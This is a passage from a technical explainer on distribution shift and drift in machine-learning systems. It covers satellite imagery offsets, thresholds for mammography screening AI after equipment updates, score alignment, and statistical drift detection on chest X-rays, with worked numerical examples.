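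Subtracting 1,000 repairs the data exactly, without new labels or retraining, but it can be difficult to know which images need it. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026) advises map-makers to check the processing version stored with each image instead of relying on its date. ESA has since reprocessed the older archive, so even an image from 2020 may contain the offset. The paper also warns that data providers process the same images differently, so training a network on one provider's data and running it on another's can cause a separate shift.

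In *EO-VAE*, Lehmann, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of mixing the two conventions in a training set. The documentation for TerraMesh, a large public collection of satellite images, states that the offset had been removed, but many images from after January 2022 still contained it. The team trained one autoencoder on the data as published and another on corrected data, and report that the correction made no statistically significant difference.

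Some scores were better with the correction and others were worse. When the networks reconstructed Sentinel-2 images, the signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) was 42.8 decibels without the correction and 37.6 with it. When they sharpened blurred images, it rose from 21.6 to 22.2 with the correction. For reconstructed radar images it fell from 37.2 to 35.2, although radar images have no such offset. The two training runs must therefore have differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the offset. Lehmann and colleagues did not test the more dangerous case, in which a network learns only from the old values and then receives the new ones.

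### Land use in 2016 and 2017

A network for satellite images can lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to the instrument. The Wild-Time benchmark by Yao and colleagues includes a land-use task, FMoW-Time, in which a network assigns each colour image to one of 62 categories, such as a park or a residential area. A network trained on images from 2002 to 2015 had an accuracy of 58.1% on held-out images from those years and 54.1% on images from 2016 and 2017.

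Accuracy in the worst test period was 46.0%, well below the average. If the two periods are the calendar years 2016 and 2017, accuracy in the other year must have been about 62%, higher than the in-distribution score. Yao and colleagues report that accuracy on this task falls with time, so 2017 was presumably the worse year.

They attribute the changes in the images to human activity, such as new construction, and did not compare instruments. Ageing sensors, new satellites or new processing could also have contributed, but the results do not show how much. A slow loss of sensitivity like Terra's is unlikely to explain a drop of 16 points within a year. A change of satellite could explain it, as could a different mix of places or categories. Separating these causes would require images of the same unchanged places from several instruments.

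Yao and colleagues tried 12 alternative training methods on this task, and none beat ordinary training on average. Training on each period in chronological order reduced accuracy on data from 2016 and 2017 to 44.3%. This method favours the most recent training data, which should have helped if the land had simply been changing in a steady direction.

### Crop maps from one year to the next

Some newer systems lose almost no accuracy from one year to the next. In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026) mapped farmland in the US state of Maine with AlphaEarth, a foundation model whose outputs Google publishes. AlphaEarth provides 64 numbers for each 10-by-10-metre square, summarising a whole year of satellite observations. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on these numbers to separate cultivated from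 uncultivated land.

The classifier was about 93.7% accurate on places it had not trained on. When trained in one year and tested in another, between 2018 and 2023, it lost only a fraction of a percentage point in most cases. The labels came from a government crop map that was itself produced by a classifier, so two people also identified 385 points from 2023 images. The new map matched their identifications at 95.3% of the points, and the government map at 91.7%.

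Most farmland stays farmland, which made the task easier. Telling crops apart is harder, but *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025) reports nearly 96% accuracy for classifiers that used AlphaEarth and were trained on US data from 2023, then tested on data from 2017 and 2020. A yearly summary probably helps in both cases, since it depends less on whether spring came early or late.

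Networks that follow a crop through the season are more affected by the weather. *SwissCrop25* (Lauber, Turkoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 73 kinds of crop and grassland in Switzerland, leaving out one year at a time. In 2024 a warm winter made cereals develop early, so images from a given date showed plants at a later stage than usual. To correct for this, the researchers added up each day's average temperature above 0 °C from 1 January. Ten days at 10 °C and twenty days at 5 °C both give a total of 100. This total indicates a plant's stage of growth better than the date does, and giving it to the networks made them more robust.

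In this test, Galileo, a foundation model for satellite data, did worse than two networks designed for the task, so pretraining alone does not guarantee stability. The test is somewhat easier than a chronological split, because a network tested on 2021 data had also trained on data from later years.

A change of place can affect a network's scores more than a change of year. In *Satellite Image Time Series Semantic Change Detection* (2024), moving to new places reduced land-cover scores by an average of 31.9% on one dataset and 10.5% on another, while moving to new dates left them about the same. New dates did affect how well the networks detected what had changed between two images.

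### Defective pixels and the age of a photograph

*Temporal Image Forensics* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2025) reviews how ordinary digital cameras age as individual pixels become damaged. The main cause appears to be neutrons from cosmic rays, which displace atoms in the silicon. A damaged pixel usually becomes a "hot pixel", which produces a signal even in darkness and looks brighter the longer the exposure. The damage appears suddenly, at a random place, and is normally permanent. Neutrons are about 100 times as dense at flight altitude as at sea level, and sensors that travelled by aeroplane developed defects correspondingly faster.

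One study in the review found 0.035 new defects per month for every million pixels. At that rate, a 20-megapixel camera gains about 84 defects in ten years, or one for every 240,000 pixels. Smaller pixels are more vulnerable. According to an empirical formula for the type of sensor in most current cameras, halving the width of the pixels gives about eight times as many new defects per square millimetre, though the eight cameras that Jöchl and Uhl measured only partly followed it. Many cameras hide defective pixels by filling in values from their neighbours. Bright dots this rare should make little difference to a network that recognises people or animals.

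The processor that runs a network also ages, but this harms the computation, not the input. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* that worn transistors switch more slowly, which can cause errors if the circuit runs too fast for them.

Forensic analysts are interested in defective pixels because these accumulate steadily and could reveal a photograph's date. Researchers have also trained networks to estimate the date directly, choosing among five periods with up to 88% accuracy. These networks probably do not detect ageing. Jöchl and Uhl found in an earlier experiment that a strong pixel defect made no difference to a network's accuracy.

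In *Device (In)Dependence of Deep Learning-based Image Age Approximation* (2024), Jöchl and Uhl then trained networks on photographs from one camera and tested them on 13 others. Ten of the 14 cameras were five pairs of the same model. For these ten, the network had to distinguish photographs taken in October and November 2014 from others taken between March and May 2015. A 12-megapixel camera would gain only two or three defects in that time, in different places on each camera. Yet two of the networks did best on photographs from the other camera of the pair, so they cannot have relied on individual defects.

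The ten cameras had apparently photographed similar places at about the same times, so autumn and spring scenery may have been enough to tell the two periods apart. Jöchl and Uhl call this content bias. It resembles the flaw in the wind-tunnel data, where a classifier identified gases by when the laboratory had recorded them.

The other four cameras had gaps of roughly five to fourteen years between the two periods. Each network did best on its own camera, and three of the four did much worse on the others. Sensor ageing would produce this result, but so would a change over the years in what each owner photographed. Photographs taken with the shutter closed would help separate the two explanations, because they contain the sensor's defects and no scenery.

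## Breast-screening software after an equipment change

When a hospital replaces a scanner or updates its software, a network's inputs can change suddenly, as they did for users of Sentinel-2 images when the new offset was introduced. Breast screening is well suited to measuring the effect because a service examines thousands of women on the same few machines and later learns which of them had cancer.

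### From a mammogram to a recall

Mammograms are X-ray images of the breast. A routine screen in the UK produces four of them, two of each breast. Two trained readers examine them, and if they disagree, a third usually decides. The service recalls women with suspicious images for further tests. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened turns out to have cancer.

A network can take the place of one reader. It passes the images through many layers of filters and combines the results into a single score s, often between 0 and 1, which should be higher for women with cancer. The software marks a woman for recall if s is at or above a fixed threshold t. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom it marks, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom it leaves alone. If π is the share of women with cancer, then

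recall rate = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · (1 − specificity)

If 0.8% of screened women have cancer and the software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the recall rate is 10.64%, made up of 0.72% with cancer and 9.92% without it. About 93% of the recalled women therefore do not have cancer.

Before a mammogram reaches the network, the mammography machine's software adjusts features such as contrast and sharpness. An update to this software can alter the fine textures that the network relies on, even if human readers barely notice the change. Suppose the threshold for recall is 0.30 and an update adds 0.15 to every score. A healthy woman who would have scored 0.20 now scores 0.35 and is recalled. The update doesn't change the ranking of the women, so the AUC stays the same and only the threshold is wrong. This is covariate shift, because the images have changed but the right diagnosis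 for each image has not. To anyone who sees only the scores, it looks like concept drift, since 0.35 now means what 0.20 used to mean.

### A software update in Scotland

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo et al., 2023) tested a commercial system called Mia on 55,916 screens from the Grampian region of Scotland. The screens dated from April 2016 to March 2019 and came from five Hologic machines of the same model. Routine screening had found 450 cancers among them. The researchers ran one version of Mia on the stored images, so its scores did not affect anyone's care.

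Mia's vendor, Kheiron, had set the threshold at 0.1117 using other data. With that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women in Grampian, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, so the problem was the threshold. Kheiron had previously adjusted the system for several kinds of machine, including an older Hologic model, but not for the one used in Grampian.

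This first failure was not drift, because the threshold was wrong from the first day. The drift became visible when Kheiron used labelled screens from Grampian to set a new threshold of 0.2938. The recall rate then jumped partway through the record, on a different date for each machine. Information stored with the images showed that the jumps coincided with an update of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8:

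| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The first readers' steady results are good evidence that the women being screened had not changed. The dates also suggest that the software update was the cause, because a change in the population is unlikely to have followed the same timetable. One machine received the update around September 2016, three others between February and May 2019, and the fifth not at all during the study. There is less evidence on accuracy after the update, because only 66 of the 450 cancers date from then, and most of those are probably from the machine updated in 2016.

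### Resetting the threshold

Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each software version, at the point where sensitivity and specificity were as close to equal as possible. This gave 0.2712 for the old version and 0.4319 for the new one. The researchers tested these thresholds on 45,444 screens that had played no part in setting them:

| | Cancers marked for recall (of 303) | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|
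| Mia, vendor's threshold | 298 | 48.3% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 277 | 13.0% |
| First reader | 261 | 5.4% |

Resetting the threshold avoided 16,033 recalls but detected 21 fewer cancers. About four fifths of the test screens came from machines that ran the old software for all or nearly all of the period. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing a threshold that had never suited these machines, rather than from correcting for the software update.

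Even a recall rate of 13.0% is above the UK's acceptable limit of 9% for two readers with arbitration. Much of the excess comes from the rule for choosing the threshold. When cancer is this rare, a network with sensitivity and specificity both about 90% recalls about 10% of the women. A higher threshold would recall fewer women but miss more cancers.

Resetting a threshold in this way also takes time. Kheiron used 97 cancers to set the threshold for the new software. The whole service found about 12 or 13 cancers a month, so collecting that many would take nearly eight months, and the recall rate would be two or three times too high in the meantime. Confirming that a woman was healthy took another three years, until her next screen. De Vries and colleagues did not require this confirmation for the period after the update because they would otherwise have had too few screens.

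### Matching scores by rank

A method called unsupervised prediction alignment avoids the wait, because it needs no diagnoses from the new equipment. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, replace each new score with the old score of the same rank. Several of the researchers worked at Kheiron, but they tested the method on a standard image network of their own, not on Mia. It works as follows:

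1. Collect the network's scores for a group of women screened on the old equipment, and calculate F_old(s), the share of them with a score of s or less.
2. Do the same for recent women screened on the new equipment, which gives F_new(s).
3. For each new score s, find its rank, F_new(s), and look up the old score with that rank:

s′ = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

4. Compare s′ with the old threshold.

Here are invented scores for ten women on each machine, in ascending order:

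| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| New machine | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the service would recall two of the ten women on the old machine and six on the new one. Alignment changes the eighth-ranked new score from 0.45 to 0.20 and the ninth from 0.55 to 0.28, so the service again recalls two women. Alignment interpolates linearly between the listed values, so the next woman's score of 0.50 becomes 0.24, just below the threshold.

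Raising the threshold on the new machine to about 0.51 would recall the same women. But alignment also keeps the meaning of a given score roughly the same, which matters to radiologists who look at the number itself. On one new scanner, the average gap between the predicted probability of cancer and its actual frequency was 0.29 before alignment and 0.14 afterwards, close to the 0.13 on the original scanner.

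### What alignment recovered

Roschewitz and colleagues set their threshold on images from a Hologic scanner and then applied it to scanners from three other manufacturers. They report Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1:

| New scanner | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
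| Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | 0.644 | 0.640 |

On the Giotto images, the sum of sensitivity and specificity rose from 129.5% to 165.1%, or about 83% each if they were equal. The sum barely changed for the other two scanners, but it can stay the same when the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifts. For example, a test with 95% sensitivity and 65% specificity has the same sum as one with 80% of each. Alignment largely restored the intended balance on all three scanners.

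About 250 unlabelled cases from the new scanner were enough for alignment, and many screening sites see 500 within days. A site with several scanners needs a separate alignment for each, so an update to one does not affect the others.

The researchers also simulated a software update by sharpening the images from one scanner. The balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted suddenly, and alignment soon restored it. Each week they fitted the alignment to scores from the previous two weeks, so the correction could not take full effect until the third week. A hospital that knows the date of an update could start a new collection of scores that day. A real update may also change several properties of an image at once, not only its sharpness.

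Alignment never changes the order of the scores, so it cannot help if the new images make cancers harder to tell from healthy tissue. The method works only if the AUC does not fall after the equipment change.

### When the patients change too

Alignment treats every change in the scores as an effect of the equipment. This is correct only if the mix of patients, including the share with cancer, has not changed. An aligned score reaches the threshold t when the woman's rank is at least F_old(t), so the recall rate always returns to its old value, even if the mix of patients has changed.

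If a network with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% screens 10,000 women, 80 of them with cancer, it marks 72 women with cancer and 992 healthy women, or 1,064 in all. If the number of cancers then doubles to 160 while the scanner stays the same, the network without alignment marks 144 women with cancer and 984 healthy women, or 1,128 in all. With alignment, it marks 1,064 again. The 64 women it no longer marks are those closest to the threshold, and almost all of them are healthy, so alignment misses few additional cancers. But the recall rate and the distribution of the aligned scores are the same as before the number of cancers doubled.

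The harm is much greater where cancer is common. Suppose a clinic for women with symptoms sees 1,000 patients, 100 of them with cancer, and the network marks 90 of these and 45 healthy women. If the number of cancers rises to 200, the fixed threshold marks 180 of them and misses 20. Alignment still marks only 135 women in total, so it must miss at least 65 cancers, however good the network is. (All these figures are invented.)

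Roschewitz and colleagues state this assumption. If the new share of cancers is known, they recommend resampling the old group to match it. If the cause of a shift is unclear, they advise against automatic correction and suggest waiting a few days so that someone can investigate. Doubling the cancers in the first example raised the uncorrected recall rate by only 0.64 percentage points, so in ordinary screening a rise from 10% to 30% cannot come from cancers alone.

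A change in which healthy women are screened is harder to rule out. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, set thresholds for three AI systems using only Swedish women in their forties, then applied them to the whole screening population. False positives rose by 130% to 232%. If a mobile unit moved to a town with younger women, alignment could correct for the difference in age as if it were a fault in the machine.

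Human readers are a useful comparison because they assess mammograms from the same women. More cancers or a different age group should affect the readers' recall rate as well as Mia's, but the update in Grampian affected only Mia's.

### How screening programmes reset thresholds

A recent British trial used this comparison. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system at 12 London sites between November 2023 and February 2024, without letting it influence care. They had set the thresholds on images from around 2016. After about two weeks they compared its recall rate with the first reader's and raised the thresholds:

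| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI before the reset | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader before the reset | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI after the reset | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader after the reset | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AI was meant to exceed the first reader by no more than two percentage points. Service 1 met this target, but Service 2 was still 5.3 points over. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so the network had kept its ability to rank the women.

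New equipment was probably one cause of the shift. In the older images, the system's recall rate was 10.9% on the Hologic model used in Grampian and 6.3% on its predecessor. Kelly and colleagues also found that the readers had become more specific since 2016, which widened the gap without any change in the AI. The share of women with cancer was higher after the reset than before it, so the mix of patients had also changed. Recall rates varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to see.

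Suppose a service screens 250 women a week and recalls 10% of them. Chance alone gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points. A jump to 30% is obvious within a week, but a rise to 12% takes about eight weeks of combined data to reach three standard deviations. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) describes a proposal that borrows such limits from factory quality control. Recall rates do not show how many cancers the software misses. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) recommends that programmes also track the cancers that appear between screens.

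A screening programme may not know that its software's scores depend on the mammography device until someone tests the software on local images. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran commercial software on 22,673 stored mammograms from a Swiss programme that had read them without AI. The software was licensed for all three of the programme's devices, but its scores, which range from 0 to 100, differed considerably between them. The programme and its radiologists had not known this. The best single threshold for flagging a mammogram was 23, but the best thresholds by device were 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. Using the device-specific thresholds reduced the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and increased the number of cancers flagged from 109 to 111 out of 130. These results are somewhat optimistic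 because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same women.

On the Philips device, resetting the threshold was not enough. The software then flagged 27 of 35 cancers, up from 23 with the single threshold, but the radiologists had caught 33. Blum and colleagues suspect that the software's training included too few images from such devices, and suggest that a programme may have to stop using AI on some machines.

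The Swedish study shows how much changing manufacturers could affect a site that kept its old threshold. With thresholds set on GE images, false positives on Philips images rose by 63% to 442%, depending on the AI system. With thresholds set on Philips images, false positives on GE images fell by 39% to 78%, but the systems also detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers. Missing cancers is the more dangerous error, since the lower recall rate that accompanies it can look like an improvement. Schurz and colleagues conclude that any change of screening equipment would require a new threshold.

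England began a much larger trial in November 2026, which is to include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). At least one radiologist will still read every image (张, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua, 2026). The 30 sites will therefore have a human recall rate to compare with the software's whenever a machine is updated or replaced.

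## Chest X-ray models and the detection of drift without labels

Breast-screening programmes eventually learn which women had cancer, but for many chest X-rays a hospital only ever has the radiologist's report and never learns whether it was right. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) explain that this makes a network's accuracy hard to track, because a diagnosis may take days, weeks or months and paying experts to label images is expensive. Software can extract labels from written reports cheaply, but drift can affect the reports too. If radiologists change their wording, the labels may change even though the patients have not.

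Labelling a small sample each month can also mislead if the sample no longer matches the hospital's patients. In this variation on an example from Kore and colleagues (the figures are invented), a hospital's patients are 90% men, so it labels X-rays from 90 men and 10 women every month. Its network gives false alarms for 8% of the men and 20% of the women, or 9.2% overall. If the patients become 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly sample still gives 9.2% because it still contains 90 men and 10 women.

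Hospitals can monitor the images and the network's outputs without waiting for a diagnosis. The usual approach is a two-sample test, which compares a reference set of older X-rays with a set of recent ones. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. In most studies, a p-value below 0.05 triggers an alarm.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on a network's outputs

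An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels contains 50,176 numbers, too many for most tests to compare well, so researchers first reduce each image to a few numbers. Black-box shift detection uses the scores that the network already produces for each finding. Lipton, Wang and Smola showed that this can work under label shift because, if the confusion matrix is invertible, any change in the class frequencies also changes the distribution of the outputs.

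The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the old and new scores for one finding. Let F_old(z) be the share of old scores that are at or below z, and F_new(z) the same share of new scores. (Prediction alignment, the correction for mammography scores, uses the same two curves.) The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 60% of the old X-rays have a pneumonia score of 0.2 or less, but only 48% of the new ones do, and that this is the largest gap at any score. Z is then 0.12. With 100 X-rays in each set, chance alone produces a gap of more than 0.19 about 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.12 is unremarkable. With 500 in each set, the limit falls to 0.086, so the same gap triggers an alarm.

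A network with 14 findings needs 14 such tests, and each could give a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the hospital raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. The limit for 500 X-rays then increases from 0.086 to about 0.11, which is still just below the observed gap.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Testing each number separately can miss a change in how the numbers go together. If high scores for pneumonia and for fluid around the lungs used to occur in the same patients and now occur in different ones, each score may have the same distribution as before. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once. It starts from a measure of similarity between two images a and b, each represented by a list of numbers:

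k(a, b) = e^(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two lists, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarity is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones. The test statistic is

MMD² = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 · mean k(old, new)

where the first two means cover pairs of different images within a set, and the third covers pairs with one image from each set. If the sets come from the same distribution, images are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

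To find out whether a value is unusually large, the test pools the images, divides them into two new groups at random many times and recalculates MMD² each time. The p-value is the share of regroupings that give a value at least as large as the real one. Here is the smallest possible example, with σ = 1 and one number per image. The old images have the values 0 and 1, and the new ones 2 and 3:

| Grouping | Similarity within first group | Similarity within second group | Mean similarity between groups | MMD² |
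|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} (the real one) | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.101 | 0.533 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.276 | −0.515 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.000 | 0.368 | 0.193 | −0.018 |

The real grouping has the largest value, but there are only three ways to divide four images into pairs, so the p-value is 1/3. Four images can never give a significant result, however different the two sets are. With ten images in each set there are more than 90,000 groupings, so a small p-value is possible.

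### How many images the tests need

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, made the comparison of such tests on which later medical studies draw. They took two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals, and altered the test images in many ways. For example, they added noise, rotated the images or removed one class. These are the shares of altered sets that some of the methods detected:

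| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the classifier's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on the classifier's outputs | 16% | 35% | 50% | not tested |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not tested |

Testing each output separately worked best overall, despite the Bonferroni correction. The size of the change mattered even more than the method. These tests detected 54% of large changes with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same share of small ones. Removing images of one class, a form of label shift, was among the hardest changes to detect.

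Some of the detected changes did no harm. In one experiment, the old images showed objects from one side and the new images from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new images. The tests also detected a difference between the original training and test sets of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in one set were slightly rotated.

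Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest a second step after an alarm. A hospital could train another network to tell old images from new ones, pick the images that this network most confidently identifies as new, and have an expert label only those. If the original network does badly on them, the change is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for between one in a thousand and one in a hundred images. The method may exaggerate the loss of accuracy, since the most unusual images are often the hardest to classify.

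### Window size and repeated tests

A hospital that runs a test continuously must choose a window, the number of recent images to compare with the reference set. A large window can reveal smaller changes but takes longer to fill. At 50 X-rays a day, 200 images take four days and 4,000 take 80. It also dilutes a sudden change. One week after a software update, a four-week window still consists mostly of images from before the update.

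Even if nothing changes, repeating the test every week with a threshold of 0.05 produces an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 93%. The hospital could apply the Bonferroni correction to the 52 tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.00096, but real changes would then be harder to detect. A permutation test that uses 999 random regroupings, a common choice, could never raise an alarm at that threshold because its smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

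### COVID-19 at a Canadian hospital system

Kore and colleagues tested three detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults. The X-rays came from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and dated from January 2016 to December 2020. The researchers had fine-tuned a network on 10,000 of the hospitals' X-rays to recognise 14 findings, and software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. The detectors all used MMD but compared different numbers:

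1. The image detector used an autoencoder that compresses each X-ray into 512 numbers. It compared these numbers, whereas the harbour alarm used an autoencoder's reconstruction error.
2. The output detector used the network's 14 scores.
3. The combined detector used both.

From March 2020, X-rays with hazy patches in both lungs became much more common, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. To test whether they could detect this change, Kore and colleagues repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. They lengthened a period if it had too few patients. The combined detector raised an alarm after COVID-19 appeared and another at the end of the first wave, with some delay. The network's AUC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed. The paper's main text reports the pandemic result only for the combined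 detector, so it is unclear whether the images or the network's outputs contributed more.

The moving reference set explains the second alarm. By the end of the first wave, the older period contained COVID-19 patients and the newer one few. If the disease had stayed at a constant level, both periods would soon have contained the same share of cases and the alarms would have stopped, even though the X-rays would still have differed from those of 2019. A fixed reference set would have kept triggering alarms for as long as that difference lasted.

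The AUC may have stayed stable for several reasons. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the network could correctly label a hazy patch without identifying the new disease. The AUC also does not depend on how common a finding is. Finally, opposite changes in individual findings can cancel out in an average over all 14. When Kore and colleagues varied the share of patients from each hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual findings changed more.

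The researchers also replaced part of a 4,000-image set with X-rays from one group of patients. The output detector was nearly as sensitive as the combined one, and the image detector was usually less sensitive. The combined detector raised an alarm when X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the set, but X-rays of patients over 65 had to replace 30%. Young patients made up 6% of the hospitals' patients and older ones 62%, so if the original set had the same mix, these replacements raised the share of young patients to about 11% and that of older patients to about 73%. Rarity does not explain every difference, because an increase in inpatients, the largest class, was easier to detect than an increase in outpatients. A hospital that relied on this detector would get earlier warnings about some groups of patients than about others.

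The detector was much less sensitive with fewer images. With 4,000 images in each set, the p-value fell below 0.05 only once X-rays of men had replaced 40% of the new set. With 500 images, it never fell below 0.1. The same detector did detect the pandemic with sets of 500, so the pandemic must have changed the X-rays far more than a large change in the ratio of men to women does.

Kore and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor indicator of drift and that hospitals should monitor the data as well. Their results also show that monitoring the data can raise an alarm while the AUC is stable. Someone must still investigate that alarm, and may find no harm to patients.

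### The same AUC with fewer correct alarms

A stable AUC can also hide a serious problem. In *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) followed a network that estimated the likelihood of COVID-19 from chest X-rays at 12 hospitals in Minnesota. It ran only on patients who had tested negative or had no test result yet. The share of eligible images that came from patients with confirmed COVID-19 fell from 139 of 683 (20.4%) in the network's first week, in November 2020, to 258 of 5,335 (4.8%) between January and mid-March 2021. The AUC was 0.70 in both periods.

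A doctor who sees a positive result needs to know how likely it is to be correct. If π is the share of patients with the disease, this probability is

π · sensitivity / (π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · (1 − specificity))

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. In November the probability that a positive result is correct would be 0.163 / (0.163 + 0.159), or about 51%. In the later period it would be 0.038 / (0.038 + 0.190), or about 17%. The network ranks patients as well as before, but five out of six positive results are now false, up from about half.

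These assumed figures are optimistic, because a network with an AUC of 0.70 cannot normally reach 80% for both. If both are 65%, the probability falls from 32% to 9%.

If the change is pure label shift, the hospital could detect it by monitoring the network's outputs. With sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the share of positive results falls from 32.2% to 22.9%. The hospital can use the new figure to work out the current share of patients with COVID-19, as in the influenza example, and tell doctors how likely a positive result now is to be correct, without retraining the network.

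Sun and colleagues report no significant drift over 19 weeks, but the study could have missed a moderate loss. They divided the later period into four parts, and the AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. The last part contained only about 47 patients with COVID-19, and its confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 0.83.

The larger drop, from an AUC of 0.80 to 0.70, occurred before the comparison began. The 0.80 came from a test on X-rays from July 2020, which were newer than the training data. Part of the drop may come from a change in who was eligible, since the July test included patients whose infection was already known. On public collections of X-rays, the AUC exceeded 0.95, far higher than the network ever achieved in use.

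### Detectable, relevant or harmful

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, designed an experiment to separate three questions about an alarm: whether a change is detectable in the data, whether it affects the network's outputs, and whether it makes those outputs worse. They used two public networks of the same type, trained on different X-ray collections, and tested both on a third. They considered five findings, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart.

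Such a network first turns an X-ray into a list of features, here 1,024 numbers. Its last layer multiplies them by weights and adds up the results to get a score for each finding. In matrix form, the scores are

z = Wh + b

where h is the list of features, W contains the weights and b is a constant for each finding. If a change δ in the features satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so the scores stay the same. For example, if a score is h₁ + h₂, raising h₁ by 1 and lowering h₂ by 1 has no effect on it.

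Badea and colleagues made six changes of this kind, three sizes for each network. They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, at three strengths for each of ten kinds of alteration, such as brightness, blur, noise and rotation. They then compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones. One monitor applied an approximate version of MMD to the features, condensed to 64 numbers, and the other applied it to the five scores:

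| Images or features tested | Alarms from the feature monitor | Alarms from the output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Altered X-rays (30 alterations, two networks) | 97% | 52% |
| Feature changes that cannot affect the scores | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Unaltered X-rays | 3 of 60 | 4 of 60 |

The feature monitor worked as intended in all six cases in the second row, because the features had changed, but no patient would have received a different result. The altered X-rays suggest that such changes are common. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the change in the features (measured by its squared size) was in directions that cannot affect the five scores.

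The output monitor is sometimes the more sensitive one. In another test, with two newer kinds of network, Badea and colleagues applied six shifts, each of which moved all the scores by a fixed amount. The output monitor detected the four largest, which also made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The feature monitor detected none of the six.

Badea and colleagues measured harm with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a finding and the correct answer (1 if the finding is present, 0 if it is not). A prediction of 0.7 gives a squared difference of 0.09 if the patient has the finding and 0.49 if not. They tried to predict how much each alteration would worsen the Brier score from the monitors' readings alone. For each kind of alteration, they fitted the relationship on one network using the other nine kinds, then tested it on the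 other network.

The shift in average probabilities was the best predictor, with a mean error of 0.0068. Always guessing the average harm gave an error of 0.0148. The two measures based on features did no better than that guess, with errors of 0.0153 and 0.0164.

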